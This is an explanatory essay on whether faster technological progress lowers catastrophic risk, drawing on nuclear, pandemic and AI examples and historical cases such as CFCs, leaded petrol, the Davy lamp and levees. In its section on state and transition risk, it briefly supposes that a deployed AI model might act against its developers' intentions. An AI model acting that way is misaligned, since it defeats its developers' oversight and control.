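# Is More Technology the Cure for Technological Risk?

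## What does the argument say, and what must be true for it to work?

Some technologies can do enough harm to threaten civilisation. Nuclear weapons are the oldest example, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now cause at least as much concern. One response is restraint, such as treaties, laboratory rules and, lately, calls to pause AI development. Another is to develop technology faster, on the grounds that protection against a dangerous technology will come from technology. Economists, investors, virologists and officials in charge of nuclear weapons have all defended some form of this view.

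The argument goes back to a 1960s idea, the "technological fix". Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, coined the term in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). He meant an invention that eases a social problem without first requiring many people to change their behaviour. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg wrote that the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a fix for war, because it left leaders with no rational alternative to peace. He conceded that this peace was fragile and that fixes tend to replace one problem with another. He thought their chief merit might be to "buy time" for slower social change.

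### The standard form

The argument runs from an observation, that technology has created a danger of catastrophe, to a recommendation, that we should develop technology faster. The observation alone does not support the recommendation. Five premises have to fill the gap:

1. The danger is already here, or it is coming anyway.
2. A countermeasure is possible: some technology can prevent, detect, block or repair the harm.
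3. Faster development brings the countermeasure sooner relative to the danger.
4. People put the countermeasure to use in time, wherever they need it.
5. The countermeasure does not create as much danger as it removes.

The argument works only if the dangerous technology will exist anyway. If people could decline to build it, nobody would need a cure for it. Defenders therefore point to weapons that already exist, or to inventions that somebody will make regardless. The physicist James Chadwick, who wrote a British government paper on the atomic bomb in 1941, recalled realising that spring that the bomb was inevitable, since other countries would soon have the same ideas. James Pethokoukis quotes him in *AI acceleration*, an issue of his newsletter *Faster, please!* that argues for developing AI quickly.

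Countermeasures can be ideas as well as physical products. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) counts vaccines, but also advances in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice), which may make nuclear war less likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis casts doubt on whether every danger has a countermeasure. It holds that continued progress will make civilisation's devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

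The premise about timing matters because faster research can shorten or lengthen the dangerous period, depending on which research speeds up. Suppose that at today's pace a dangerous capability arrives in ten years and its countermeasure in thirty, leaving the world exposed for twenty years. If all research goes twice as fast, the danger arrives in five years and the countermeasure in fifteen, so the exposure starts earlier but lasts only ten years. If only the dangerous research goes twice as fast, the danger arrives in five years but the countermeasure still takes thirty, and the exposure grows to twenty-five years.

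A countermeasure protects nobody until people use it. The deployment lag is the time between its invention and its use wherever it is needed. In 2009, a new H1N1 influenza virus spread so quickly that it strained the industry's capacity to prepare vaccines, according to *A flu virus risk worth taking* (Fauci, Nabel and Collins, 2011). Influenza vaccines were an old technology by then, but manufacturers were short of time.

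The last premise is that developing and using a countermeasure removes more danger than it creates. Research on a defence may require making the threat it is meant to stop, and the finished defence may have an offensive use.

### How to describe the danger

An *existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that a world war fought with conventional weapons, however horrible, would not qualify because humanity could eventually recover. The five premises can apply to smaller disasters, but much of the theoretical literature concerns existential ones.

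The *hazard rate* is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. For natural existential catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 per year. Estimates that include risks from human inventions are much higher. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh repeats this figure in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture. Spread evenly over a hundred years, a one in six chance is a hazard rate of about one in 550 per year. Ord's figure is a considered judgement, and there is no long record of past cases to check it against.

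*Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The probability of lasting survival is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk and e is about 2.718. For example, a hazard rate of 0.1% per year that lasts a thousand years and then vanishes gives a cumulative risk of 1, and so a 37% chance of survival. Cumulative risk can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% for ever, cumulative risk would grow without limit and the chance of lasting survival would be zero. For lasting survival to be possible, the hazard rate must therefore fall towards zero fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite, however low the rate is today.

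Researchers also apply this sum to a limited period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how countries could verify a slowdown in AI, uses a scenario that assumes unpaced development carries a 75% probability of catastrophe during the "takeoff", the period of rapid advance towards AI that outperforms top experts. That probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39 over the period.

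Risks also differ in where the hazard comes from, a distinction that the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *State risk* lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. For example, every additional year with nuclear arsenals that lack reliable safeguards is another year in which an accident could start a war. *Transition risk*, which some writers call step risk, comes from developing or introducing something new. The first run of a much more powerful AI system, for instance, might go wrong whether it happens this year or in ten years.

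One technology can carry both state risk and transition risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company might divide its computing power. It counts state risk per month, because an AI model in use has repeated opportunities to be misused or to act against its developers' intentions. It counts transition risk per unit of capability gained, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. Slower research spreads the same gains over more months. If we ignore what safety researchers learn in the extra time, this adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a complete pause instead stops transition risk for as long as it lasts, while state risk from the existing systems continues but declines as safety knowledge grows.

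Knowledge or tools are *dual use* if they can serve both protection and harm. For example, better biological modelling can help to design a vaccine or a pathogen. The *offence–defence balance* compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. Weinberg thought that in 1966 the hydrogen bomb still gave the aggressor a great advantage, meaning that the balance favoured offence.

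### Three versions

People who call for faster technology do not all want to speed up the same things. In Leigh's lecture, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability, A, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, D. In these terms, one can try to raise both together, to raise D faster than A, or to raise A because D depends on it.

*General acceleration* means speeding up technological progress across the board. Its defenders claim that progress as a whole leads out of the dangerous period, even if not every invention is safe, so getting through it faster means less exposure. Pethokoukis argues that if making AI safe takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty leaves less time at risk. He says the same of nuclear weapons, whose early models were more dangerous than today's because they had fewer safety protocols and controls. In biology,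 the hope is to move quickly from a world in which many people can engineer pathogens to one that can also detect new diseases easily and develop vaccines against them. This version depends most on the premise about timing, because nobody chooses which technologies come first. Progress has to deliver enough protection by itself, or make societies rich enough to pay for it.

*Selective acceleration* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Its older name is differential technological development, and a recent version is d/acc, the programme of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on general acceleration, but they note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research. In Gan's model of AI, selective acceleration means shifting computing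 power towards safety research, which starts with only 5% of the total, compared with 50% for capabilities research. For nuclear weapons, Weinberg proposed civil defence, meaning shelters and similar protection for the population. He believed that a world with hydrogen bombs and adequate civil defence was less likely to slide into nuclear war than one with the bombs alone. All these proposals assume that someone can tell in advance which technologies protect, and can speed them up without also speeding up the dangerous ones. Both are harder when technologies are dual-use, meaning that they can serve protective or dangerous ends.

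The remaining version, the *own-cure claim*, is that people must advance a particular dangerous technology because it supplies its own cure. Fauci, Nabel and Collins, then senior officials at the US National Institutes of Health, made this claim for research on H5N1 bird flu. Scientists had engineered forms of the virus that could spread between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. The three officials acknowledged that the laboratory virus did not exist in nature, but argued that "much good can come from generating a potentially dangerous virus in the laboratory". Knowing which mutations allow the virus to spread among mammals could help health officials recognise a threatening strain months earlier, start on vaccines before an outbreak and find new drug targets. The three also accepted that a pandemic virus might arise in ways the experiments had not predicted.

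Nuclear officials reasoned in much the same way. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, John McCone, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission from 1958 to 1961, defended nuclear tests by saying they served mainly to develop defensive systems, including warheads for missiles that would shoot down other missiles. In the 1980s, the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress, described proposals for space-based defenses against Soviet missiles, including X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions.

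In AI, the own-cure claim holds that researchers cannot learn to control powerful systems without powerful systems to study and work with. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a related possibility in its equations by making the productivity of safety research depend on the capability of current models. If stronger models make that research more productive, freezing capability also slows the search for safeguards.

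The own-cure claim must meet a condition that the other versions can avoid. The dangerous work must produce useful knowledge that no safer method could provide soon enough, and that knowledge must reduce the danger by more than the work adds.

### Safety and benefits

The safety argument, that faster progress makes catastrophe less likely, is often made alongside a separate benefits argument that leads to the same recommendation. The benefits argument is that faster progress brings cures, longer lives and wealth, which justify accepting some risk of catastrophe. Andreessen (2023) makes both arguments in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, claiming that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created, and that any slowing of AI will cause deaths.

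The benefits argument does not depend on any of the five premises. A person can believe that no countermeasure to some danger will ever exist and still think the cures are worth the risk. That person does need a way to compare gains with risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) attempts this comparison by modelling what would happen if science paused. In the model, population grows more slowly once a "time of perils" begins, because people then face an added yearly probability of dying from unnatural causes. But pausing science also slows population growth, because mortality stops improving for a while. Depending on the sizes of these effects, continuing science can be better overall even if it makes the world more dangerous.

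How much risk is justified depends on the kind of benefit. Pethokoukis summarises work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic gain alone, since even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. Jones makes an exception for AI that would help people live longer, because a gain in years of life directly offsets a risk to life. Leigh argues that a society that doubles both its output and its extinction risk has made a much worse bargain than the national accounts suggest.

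Evidence for one argument is therefore not evidence for the other. A cancer drug that saves a million lives a year strengthens the case for benefits but does not directly change the hazard rate. Proof that faster progress lowers cumulative risk would support the safety argument even if nobody became richer or healthier. Wealth can count towards safety, but only indirectly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for protection, and that protection lowers the hazard rate.

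In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that in a world that already has risky technology, some rate of technological growth minimises cumulative risk, and that this rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk, so both arguments support it. Once growth exceeds that rate, speeding it up further adds risk, and only the benefits argument can still support doing so.

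## How often has new technology fixed the harm done by old technology?

People who trust in countermeasures usually point to history. Industrial societies have poisoned their air, water and workers many times, and later inventions have often removed most of the harm. If that pattern is reliable, it supports two of the five premises, namely that a countermeasure is possible and that people will use it in time. But the cases differ a good deal in how long the repair took, who forced it to happen and what new problems it caused.

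### The optimists' case

Andreessen backs his claim about material problems with seven examples. He pairs starvation with the Green Revolution (the high-yield crops of the 1960s), darkness with electric lighting, cold with indoor heating, heat with air conditioning, isolation with the internet, pandemics with vaccines, and poverty with technology in general. All seven hardships are older than industry, so the list is good evidence that technology relieves natural hardship, but it includes no case of technology repairing damage caused by technology. His environmental examples come closer. He notes that carbon emissions per person in the United States are lower than a century ago, and argues that stagnant societies ruin nature, citing the Soviet Union and the Aral Sea. The Aral Sea is an awkward example because it dried up after Soviet engineers diverted its rivers to irrigate cotton.

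Vitalik Buterin supplies the missing half in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He observes that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem which the next version fixes. Smog, acid rain and the ozone layer are among his examples, and the numbers behind them are impressive. American power plants, for instance, cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain, by more than 90% between 1990 and 2020. Buterin adds that none of this happened by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to make it recover. (His own programme for steering technology is a separate matter.)

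The physicist David Deutsch offers a reason to expect the pattern to continue. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can achieve any physical change, such as deflecting an asteroid, once they know how, unless a law of nature forbids it. If some other obstacle stopped them whatever they knew, it would be a regularity of nature, and so itself a law. He concludes that every problem is soluble unless physics forbids the solution. In an interview with Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he applies this conclusion broadly, attributing all evils, including war, to lack of knowledge.

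Deutsch argues for speed because nobody can foresee every danger. Predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it, so we cannot predict all the problems that discoveries will bring. Prevention works only against dangers that somebody has thought of. For the rest, a society must be able to respond after the danger appears, which takes knowledge, wealth and the habit of creating both quickly. According to getAbstract's summary of the book, he warns that "static societies" cannot create new knowledge, so their problems turn into disasters. His priorities on climate change follow the same reasoning. He told Horgan that cutting carbon dioxide should come third, after geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet) and measures to soften the effects on people.

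This argument that countermeasures are possible is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish when they will arrive. Deutsch's formulation covers changes made in a given time with given resources, and a defence achievable in fifty years may be impossible in five. He claims only that people can solve their problems, not that they will. Judging whether they will do so soon enough requires looking at how repairs have gone in practice.

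### Side effects found late

Household refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which are all toxic, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found a replacement, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are neither flammable nor toxic. Midgley demonstrated this to chemists in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. CFCs solved the problem of toxic refrigerants almost completely, and manufacturers went on to use them in spray cans and foam.

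CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they are so stable, but that stability also means almost nothing breaks them down near the ground. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields living things from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, forty-six years after Midgley's discovery. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

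A more cautious chemist in 1930 would probably not have foreseen the harm from CFCs, since nobody then knew how chlorine destroys ozone. Later technology exposed it. In the early 1970s, James Lovelock used a detector he had invented in the 1950s to show that CFCs had spread through the atmosphere, and his measurements prompted Rowland to ask where the gases ended up. This supports Deutsch's argument, because a world that had stopped inventing in 1930 would have kept its CFCs and never known that they were damaging the ozone layer.

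Substitutes for CFCs were slower to arrive. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, mostly dropped its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It first required countries to cut the main CFCs by about half, and later amendments required a phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere.

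The World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined since about 2000 by roughly a third relative to levels before the ozone hole. Under current policies, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the next full one is due on 31 December 2026, according to the US agency NOAA's timetable. The recovery also depends on enforcing the bans. After 2012, monitoring stations detected new emissions of one banned CFC, which researchers traced largely to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the source became public.

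Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to the ozone layer. But HFCs warm the climate, as scientists could expect, having known since 1975 that gases of this kind trap heat. Over a century, a tonne of the most common HFC traps about 1,400 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide. That is still an improvement on the CFC it mostly replaced, which traps over 10,000 times as much heat as carbon dioxide. However, sales of air conditioners and refrigerators were growing so fast that HFCs could become a large source of warming. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Montreal Protocol to cut HFCs by 80 to 85% by the late 2040s. WMO counts 164 parties to this amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

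Some of the newest refrigerants break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water. Scientists are still studying its long-term effects. Other equipment uses propane, carbon dioxide or, once again, ammonia, with better seals and controls than engineers had in the 1920s.

Refrigeration is safer than in 1925, and since the 1980s each replacement has done less damage than the last, so an optimist can fairly call this a success. But the switch from ammonia to CFCs shows that the harm a fix can do isn't limited by the size of the problem it solves. It replaced a danger that killed people one household at a time with one that could have affected everyone on Earth. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065.

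### A remedy nobody had to use

Midgley also helped develop leaded petrol. In December 1921, he and his colleagues at General Motors found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, the uncontrolled burning of fuel that wastes power and damages engines. They knew that ethanol also works, but it had to make up a sizeable share of the fuel. A few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon were enough, and the company could patent its use. Sales of leaded petrol began in 1923.

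The danger of leaded petrol was known early, unlike the effect of CFCs on ozone. Physicians had known for centuries that lead is a poison. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure at a plant in New Jersey, some of them in violent delirium. At a government conference the following May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that hardly anyone would notice before leaded petrol was in use almost everywhere. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined garage workers and drivers for a few months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study, most of which industry funded for the next four decades.

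The remedy for leaded petrol finally came through a law aimed at smog, the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required deep cuts in the exhaust gases that cause it. Carmakers complied by fitting catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so from 1974 the government required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. Further limits on lead followed, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. In national surveys, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

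That was 98 years after the first sale. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 each, because of childhood exposure to leaded petrol.

New technology helped, since the catalytic converter gave carmakers a commercial reason to want lead removed from petrol and better refining made unleaded fuel cheaper. But a workable alternative had existed from the start, so faster invention in the 1930s might not have helped. The companies that sold lead kept the profit, while the harm fell on everyone who breathed the fumes. When incentives are split this way, the delay in deploying a fix depends more on politics than on research. Some lead substitutes also caused problems. MTBE, for example, leaked from storage tanks into American groundwater, and California banned its use in petrol from 2004.

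### Riskier behaviour under protection

A protective device can work as intended and still leave people in as much danger as before if they respond by taking more risks. This is called *risk compensation*. The miner's safety lamp is one of the oldest examples, though a disputed one.

Coal seams give off methane, which miners' candles could ignite. On 25 May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead in north-east England, killed 92 men and boys. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015) describes how the disaster led local campaigners to ask the chemist Humphry Davy for help. Davy found that a flame does not pass through fine wire gauze, because the metal carries off its heat. A lamp with its flame enclosed in gauze could therefore burn in explosive air without igniting it. The first trial underground, at Hebburn colliery on 9 January 1816, succeeded.

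More miners died after the Davy lamp was introduced than before. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that accidents had killed 447 people in the mines of Northumberland and Durham in the eighteen years before 1816, and 538 in the eighteen years after. The nineteenth-century *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain* gives several reasons. Mines were getting deeper, producing more coal and employing more people. Owners also used the lamp to open seams that had been too gassy to work. Walker colliery, which its owners had abandoned in 1811, reopened in 1818 with Davy lamps, and other collieries mined the pillars of coal that earlier miners had left standing.

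The Bensham seam at Wallsend colliery shows how dangerous the new workings could be. The mining engineer John Buddle called it "prodigiously fiery". When miners reached it in 1820, they could make a gas light by drilling a hole in the coal and pushing in a tin pipe, according to *Annals of Coal Mining*. Gas piped to the surface from one sealed-off district burned in a flame eight or nine feet long for at least nineteen years. An explosion in the seam killed 52 people in 1821, and another killed 102 on 18 June 1835.

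James looks at deaths relative to output and finds a different trend. The number of miners killed per million tons of coal in the north-east rose steeply until 1815, then fell just as steeply and kept declining, apart from a jump in 1844. The two sets of figures are compatible because output grew. Neither isolates the effect of the lamp, since no comparable group of mines went without it while everything else stayed the same. The evidence supports the view that the lamp made coal safer to extract and that the industry used much of that gain to extract more coal from more dangerous places. For a danger that could end civilisation, the total risk matters rather than the risk per use, and a device that halves the risk of each use while tripling the number of uses makes the total worse.

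*English Mine Explosions*, a nineteenth-century article in Scientific American, tells of miners in one pit who treated the safety lamp as a charm that kept gas away. The story is hearsay and conveniently blames the workers, many of whom refused to use the lamp because it gave so little light. The owners' response is better documented. A committee formed at South Shields after an explosion in 1839 concluded that relying on the lamp was a fatal error and that the industry had comparatively neglected the far more important matter of ventilation.

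The lamp was also unsafe in strong draughts. A current of six or seven feet per second blew the flame against the gauze and could heat the gauze enough to ignite the gas outside, as Thomas (2015) explains in *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world*. Davy knew this and told users to shield the lamp. Buddle, who followed the advice, had between 1,000 and 1,500 lamps in daily use for twenty years and knew of no explosion that any of them had caused. Yet some mining engineers first heard of the precaution at the 1835 inquiry.

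Coal mining became much safer in the second half of the nineteenth century. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, find that the rate of fatal accidents fell by 50 to 75% in every country they studied except Prussia, and that deaths from firedamp explosions fell almost to zero in the 1890s. They attribute most of the improvement to a long series of small inventions, above all better lamps and mechanical fans. In their statistical tests on France and Prussia, greater use of fans was associated with fewer explosion deaths, while the effects of new laws were mixed. In Britain, much of the fall in death rates came before effective inspection began in 1872.

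Coal mine safety is probably the best evidence for the optimists among these cases, because technology did more than regulation to protect miners and eventually improved faster than the danger grew. But this took most of a century. In 1868 about 60% of British safety lamps were still variants of Davy's, although Belgium had required a better type in its mines since 1851. Research also misled people at times. Two eminent French scientists wrongly concluded that coal dust could not explode without firedamp, and French investigators accepted this for decades. In 1906 an explosion at Courrières killed 1,099 miners.

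Levees, the raised banks that keep rivers and the sea off low ground, draw people into danger much as the lamp did. People build on land that used to flood every few years once it is dry enough. After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in 1965, the US Congress authorised a new system of levees and floodwalls. The planning scholar Raymond Burby reported in 2006 that 79% of the benefits in the official case for the project came from buildings that did not yet exist. Developers went on to build tens of thousands of homes. When Hurricane Katrina broke through the defences in August 2005, water covered about 80% of the city.

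A levee can increase expected flood losses if the property behind it grows enough in value. The expected yearly loss is the probability of a flood multiplied by the value of what it would destroy. If a levee cuts the probability from one in ten to one in a hundred, the expected loss falls by 90% as long as the property behind it stays the same, but doubles if the property grows twentyfold. The losses also come from a rare flood that overwhelms people instead of frequent small ones they learn to live with.

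Md Ruknul Ferdous and colleagues (2020) compared stretches of the Jamuna River flood plain in Bangladesh with different levels of flood protection. Population had grown faster where protection was stronger, and in the flood of 2017 the death rate was lower where protection was weaker. Flood protection has worked better in the Netherlands. After a sea flood killed 1,836 people there in 1953, the government rebuilt its sea defences, designing those along the most populous stretch of coast to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. Many more people and much more wealth now lie behind them, and the sea has not broken through since. The Dutch reduced the probability of flooding faster than the population and wealth at risk grew, and they have kept funding the defences.

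How far people offset protection varies. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had saved no lives overall, because protected drivers drove less carefully and killed more pedestrians. Later work has mostly found much less offsetting. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for example, concluded in 2003 that seat belt laws save lives and found no significant sign that belted drivers take more risks. Unlike seat belts, which don't open up new roads, the lamp and the levee made whole coal seams and flood plains usable, which gave mine owners a reason to send in miners and developers a reason to build.

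Deutsch complains to Horgan that the same worry leads people to delay and play down research on geoengineering, which they fear will distract from cutting carbon dioxide. The historical cases show that this fear is reasonable, though not that it is right. Much would depend on whether governments treated a cooler planet as extra safety or as permission to emit more.

### Repairs need survivors

All these repairs came after harm that people could see. Antarctic ozone will recover about eighty years after the hole was discovered. Lead poisoned three generations. British miners died in hundreds of explosions while engineers improved lamps and fans. Societies learned from each failure because most of their members survived it.

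In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work against a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because there would be no second attempt. Buterin's pattern, in which the next version of technology repairs the last, breaks down if the damage is total or spreads faster than anyone can respond, even if a solution was possible in principle.

The historical record also has a gap that more cases cannot fill, because people looking back will always find that humanity survived, whether the dangers it met were small or it was lucky. In their 2010 paper *Anthropic Shadow*, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this leads observers to underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could end humanity. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias, and some think that our survival is still evidence of lower risk.

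Even if we ignore the gap, a perfect record wouldn't show that the risks were small. Suppose humanity has faced twenty new and serious dangers and survived them all. If each had carried a 14% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving all twenty would still have been about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record would therefore rule out only risks above about 14% per danger. The calculation also treats the dangers as alike, but they can differ as much as a refrigerant and an engineered virus.

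The ozone case may have been a closer call than it looks. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had built its refrigerants and sprays around bromine, he said, the world would have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the cause. Manufacturers chose chlorine without knowing that the ozone layer was at risk.

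The historical record is still useful. Disasters that kill thousands or millions leave many survivors, so we can learn from them how such harms begin and how quickly people react. The record is good evidence that people can repair slow, visible damage, especially once those who cause it have a reason to stop. It contains no examples of people repairing, or failing to repair, harm that is sudden and total.

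### The cost of standing still

Optimists reply that refusing new technology also harms people. About four in ten children died before their fifth birthday in 1800, compared with fewer than four in a hundred today. If a society had stopped inventing in 1800 for fear of what might follow, its children would have kept dying at the old rate. Andreessen adds that societies without growth start fighting over what they have, which ends in collapse.

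Existing fixes also wear out, so halting research would not preserve today's level of safety for long. Deutsch's example, according to getAbstract's summary, is antibiotics, which become less effective as bacteria evolve resistance. Resistant infections directly killed an estimated 1.27 million people in 2019.

Technology can also protect against natural threats. Humans have begun to build a defence against asteroids like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. In September 2022 NASA flew a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. Only a society with advanced technology can do this, and some of that technology, especially rockets, came out of weapons programmes.

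The strength of this reply depends on what the alternative is. Nearly all the deaths from stagnation belong to the benefits argument, because child mortality and resistant infections do not threaten humanity's survival. Natural extinction belongs to the safety argument, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a risk of less than one in 870,000 per year. At that rate, delaying all protection against natural threats for fifty years would add at most about one chance in 17,000 of extinction. If the same delay lowered the risk from human inventions by one in a thousand, it would be worthwhile on grounds of survival alone, because it would remove many times more risk than it added.

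The natural estimate is based partly on how long humanity has already survived, so the survivorship objection applies to it too. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who derived the estimate in 2019, also looked at how long other mammals and early human species lasted. Our own survival does not bias that evidence in the same way, and the extinction rates they found were broadly in line with their estimate.

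The reply succeeds against a permanent halt. A civilisation that never learned to stop asteroids or supervolcanoes would face the natural hazard rate forever, so its chance of surviving indefinitely would be zero. But at that rate it would have, on average, more than 870,000 years to learn how.

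## Does faster progress lower the total risk of catastrophe?

Staying at the same level of technology is much riskier for a society that already has nuclear weapons than for one that faces only natural threats. With a constant 0.1% chance of destruction each year, civilisation would last a thousand years on average. People who hope for a longer future usually believe that we live in a "time of perils", an idea they often credit to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, we can already destroy ourselves and cannot yet make ourselves safe, but the danger will pass if we survive long enough.

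Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that we should usually hurry through a dangerous period rather than slow down. Aschenbrenner, who wrote the first version of the paper alone in 2019, has since put the point more bluntly: "It is stagnation that is risky", as quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion. The joint paper of December 2024 sets out the conditions under which this is true, which are narrower than the quotation suggests.

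### Less time at each level of danger

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. A stands for everything a society can do, including engineering pathogens and making vaccines against them. Technology passes through the levels in a fixed order, and only the speed can change.

Cumulative risk, X, is the area under the curve that plots the hazard rate over time, and the chance of lasting survival is e^(−X). One can add up this area year by year, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it up by level of technology:

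X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. The risk at each level is the hazard rate multiplied by the time a society spends there. Doubling the speed halves that time and therefore halves the risk.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% per year today, and a stage with a rate of 0.3% lies between us and complete safety. If each stage takes fifty years, cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82%. At twice the speed, each stage takes twenty-five years, cumulative risk is 0.1, and the chance of survival is 90%. The faster world would still look worse for a long time. After fifty years, its chance of having survived is 90%, against 95% for the slower world. But the slower world still has the more dangerous stage ahead of it.

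In this model, the height of the peak in danger makes no difference, because every society that keeps advancing has to cross it. One commenter in the forum discussion objects that the argument would probably fail if the peak were high enough, but stopping short of the peak would keep the hazard rate at its present level forever, which makes catastrophe certain in the end.

The result requires cumulative risk to be finite. If the hazard rate never falls, or falls too slowly, the chance of lasting survival is zero. A temporary burst of progress can't change that, but a permanent acceleration sometimes can. For example, if the hazard rate is 1/A per century and A grows as 1 + t, where t is time in centuries, cumulative risk is infinite. If A instead grows as (1 + t)², cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%.

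### Why the danger might pass

So far, the model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. The philosopher David Thorstad showed how much depends on this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). If the risk stays at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity can expect to survive five more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century would raise that number to only six, because the old risk would return afterwards. The benefits of preventing extinction are as enormous as people often claim only if the risk is temporary, and Thorstad thinks the people who make this claim have done little to show that it is.

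Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the idea has had little defence, and offer an economic one. They add a planner, an idealised government that decides how much consumption to give up for safety. This can mean spending on safeguards such as pandemic detection or banning a profitable but dangerous technology. Consumption is C = A·x, where x is the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy, and the hazard rate is

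δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard rate. α sets how quickly the hazard rate rises as technology advances, and β sets how quickly it falls as society sacrifices consumption for safety. The condition β > α means that when technology advances, society can always lower the hazard rate by keeping consumption the same and spending the whole gain on safety.

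In this model, a poor society takes the risks that come with growth because people badly need the extra consumption. As they get richer, each further gain matters less and they have more to lose, so they buy more safety. The hazard rate therefore rises at first and later falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality follows it as countries develop. Others have since found it in some kinds of pollution.

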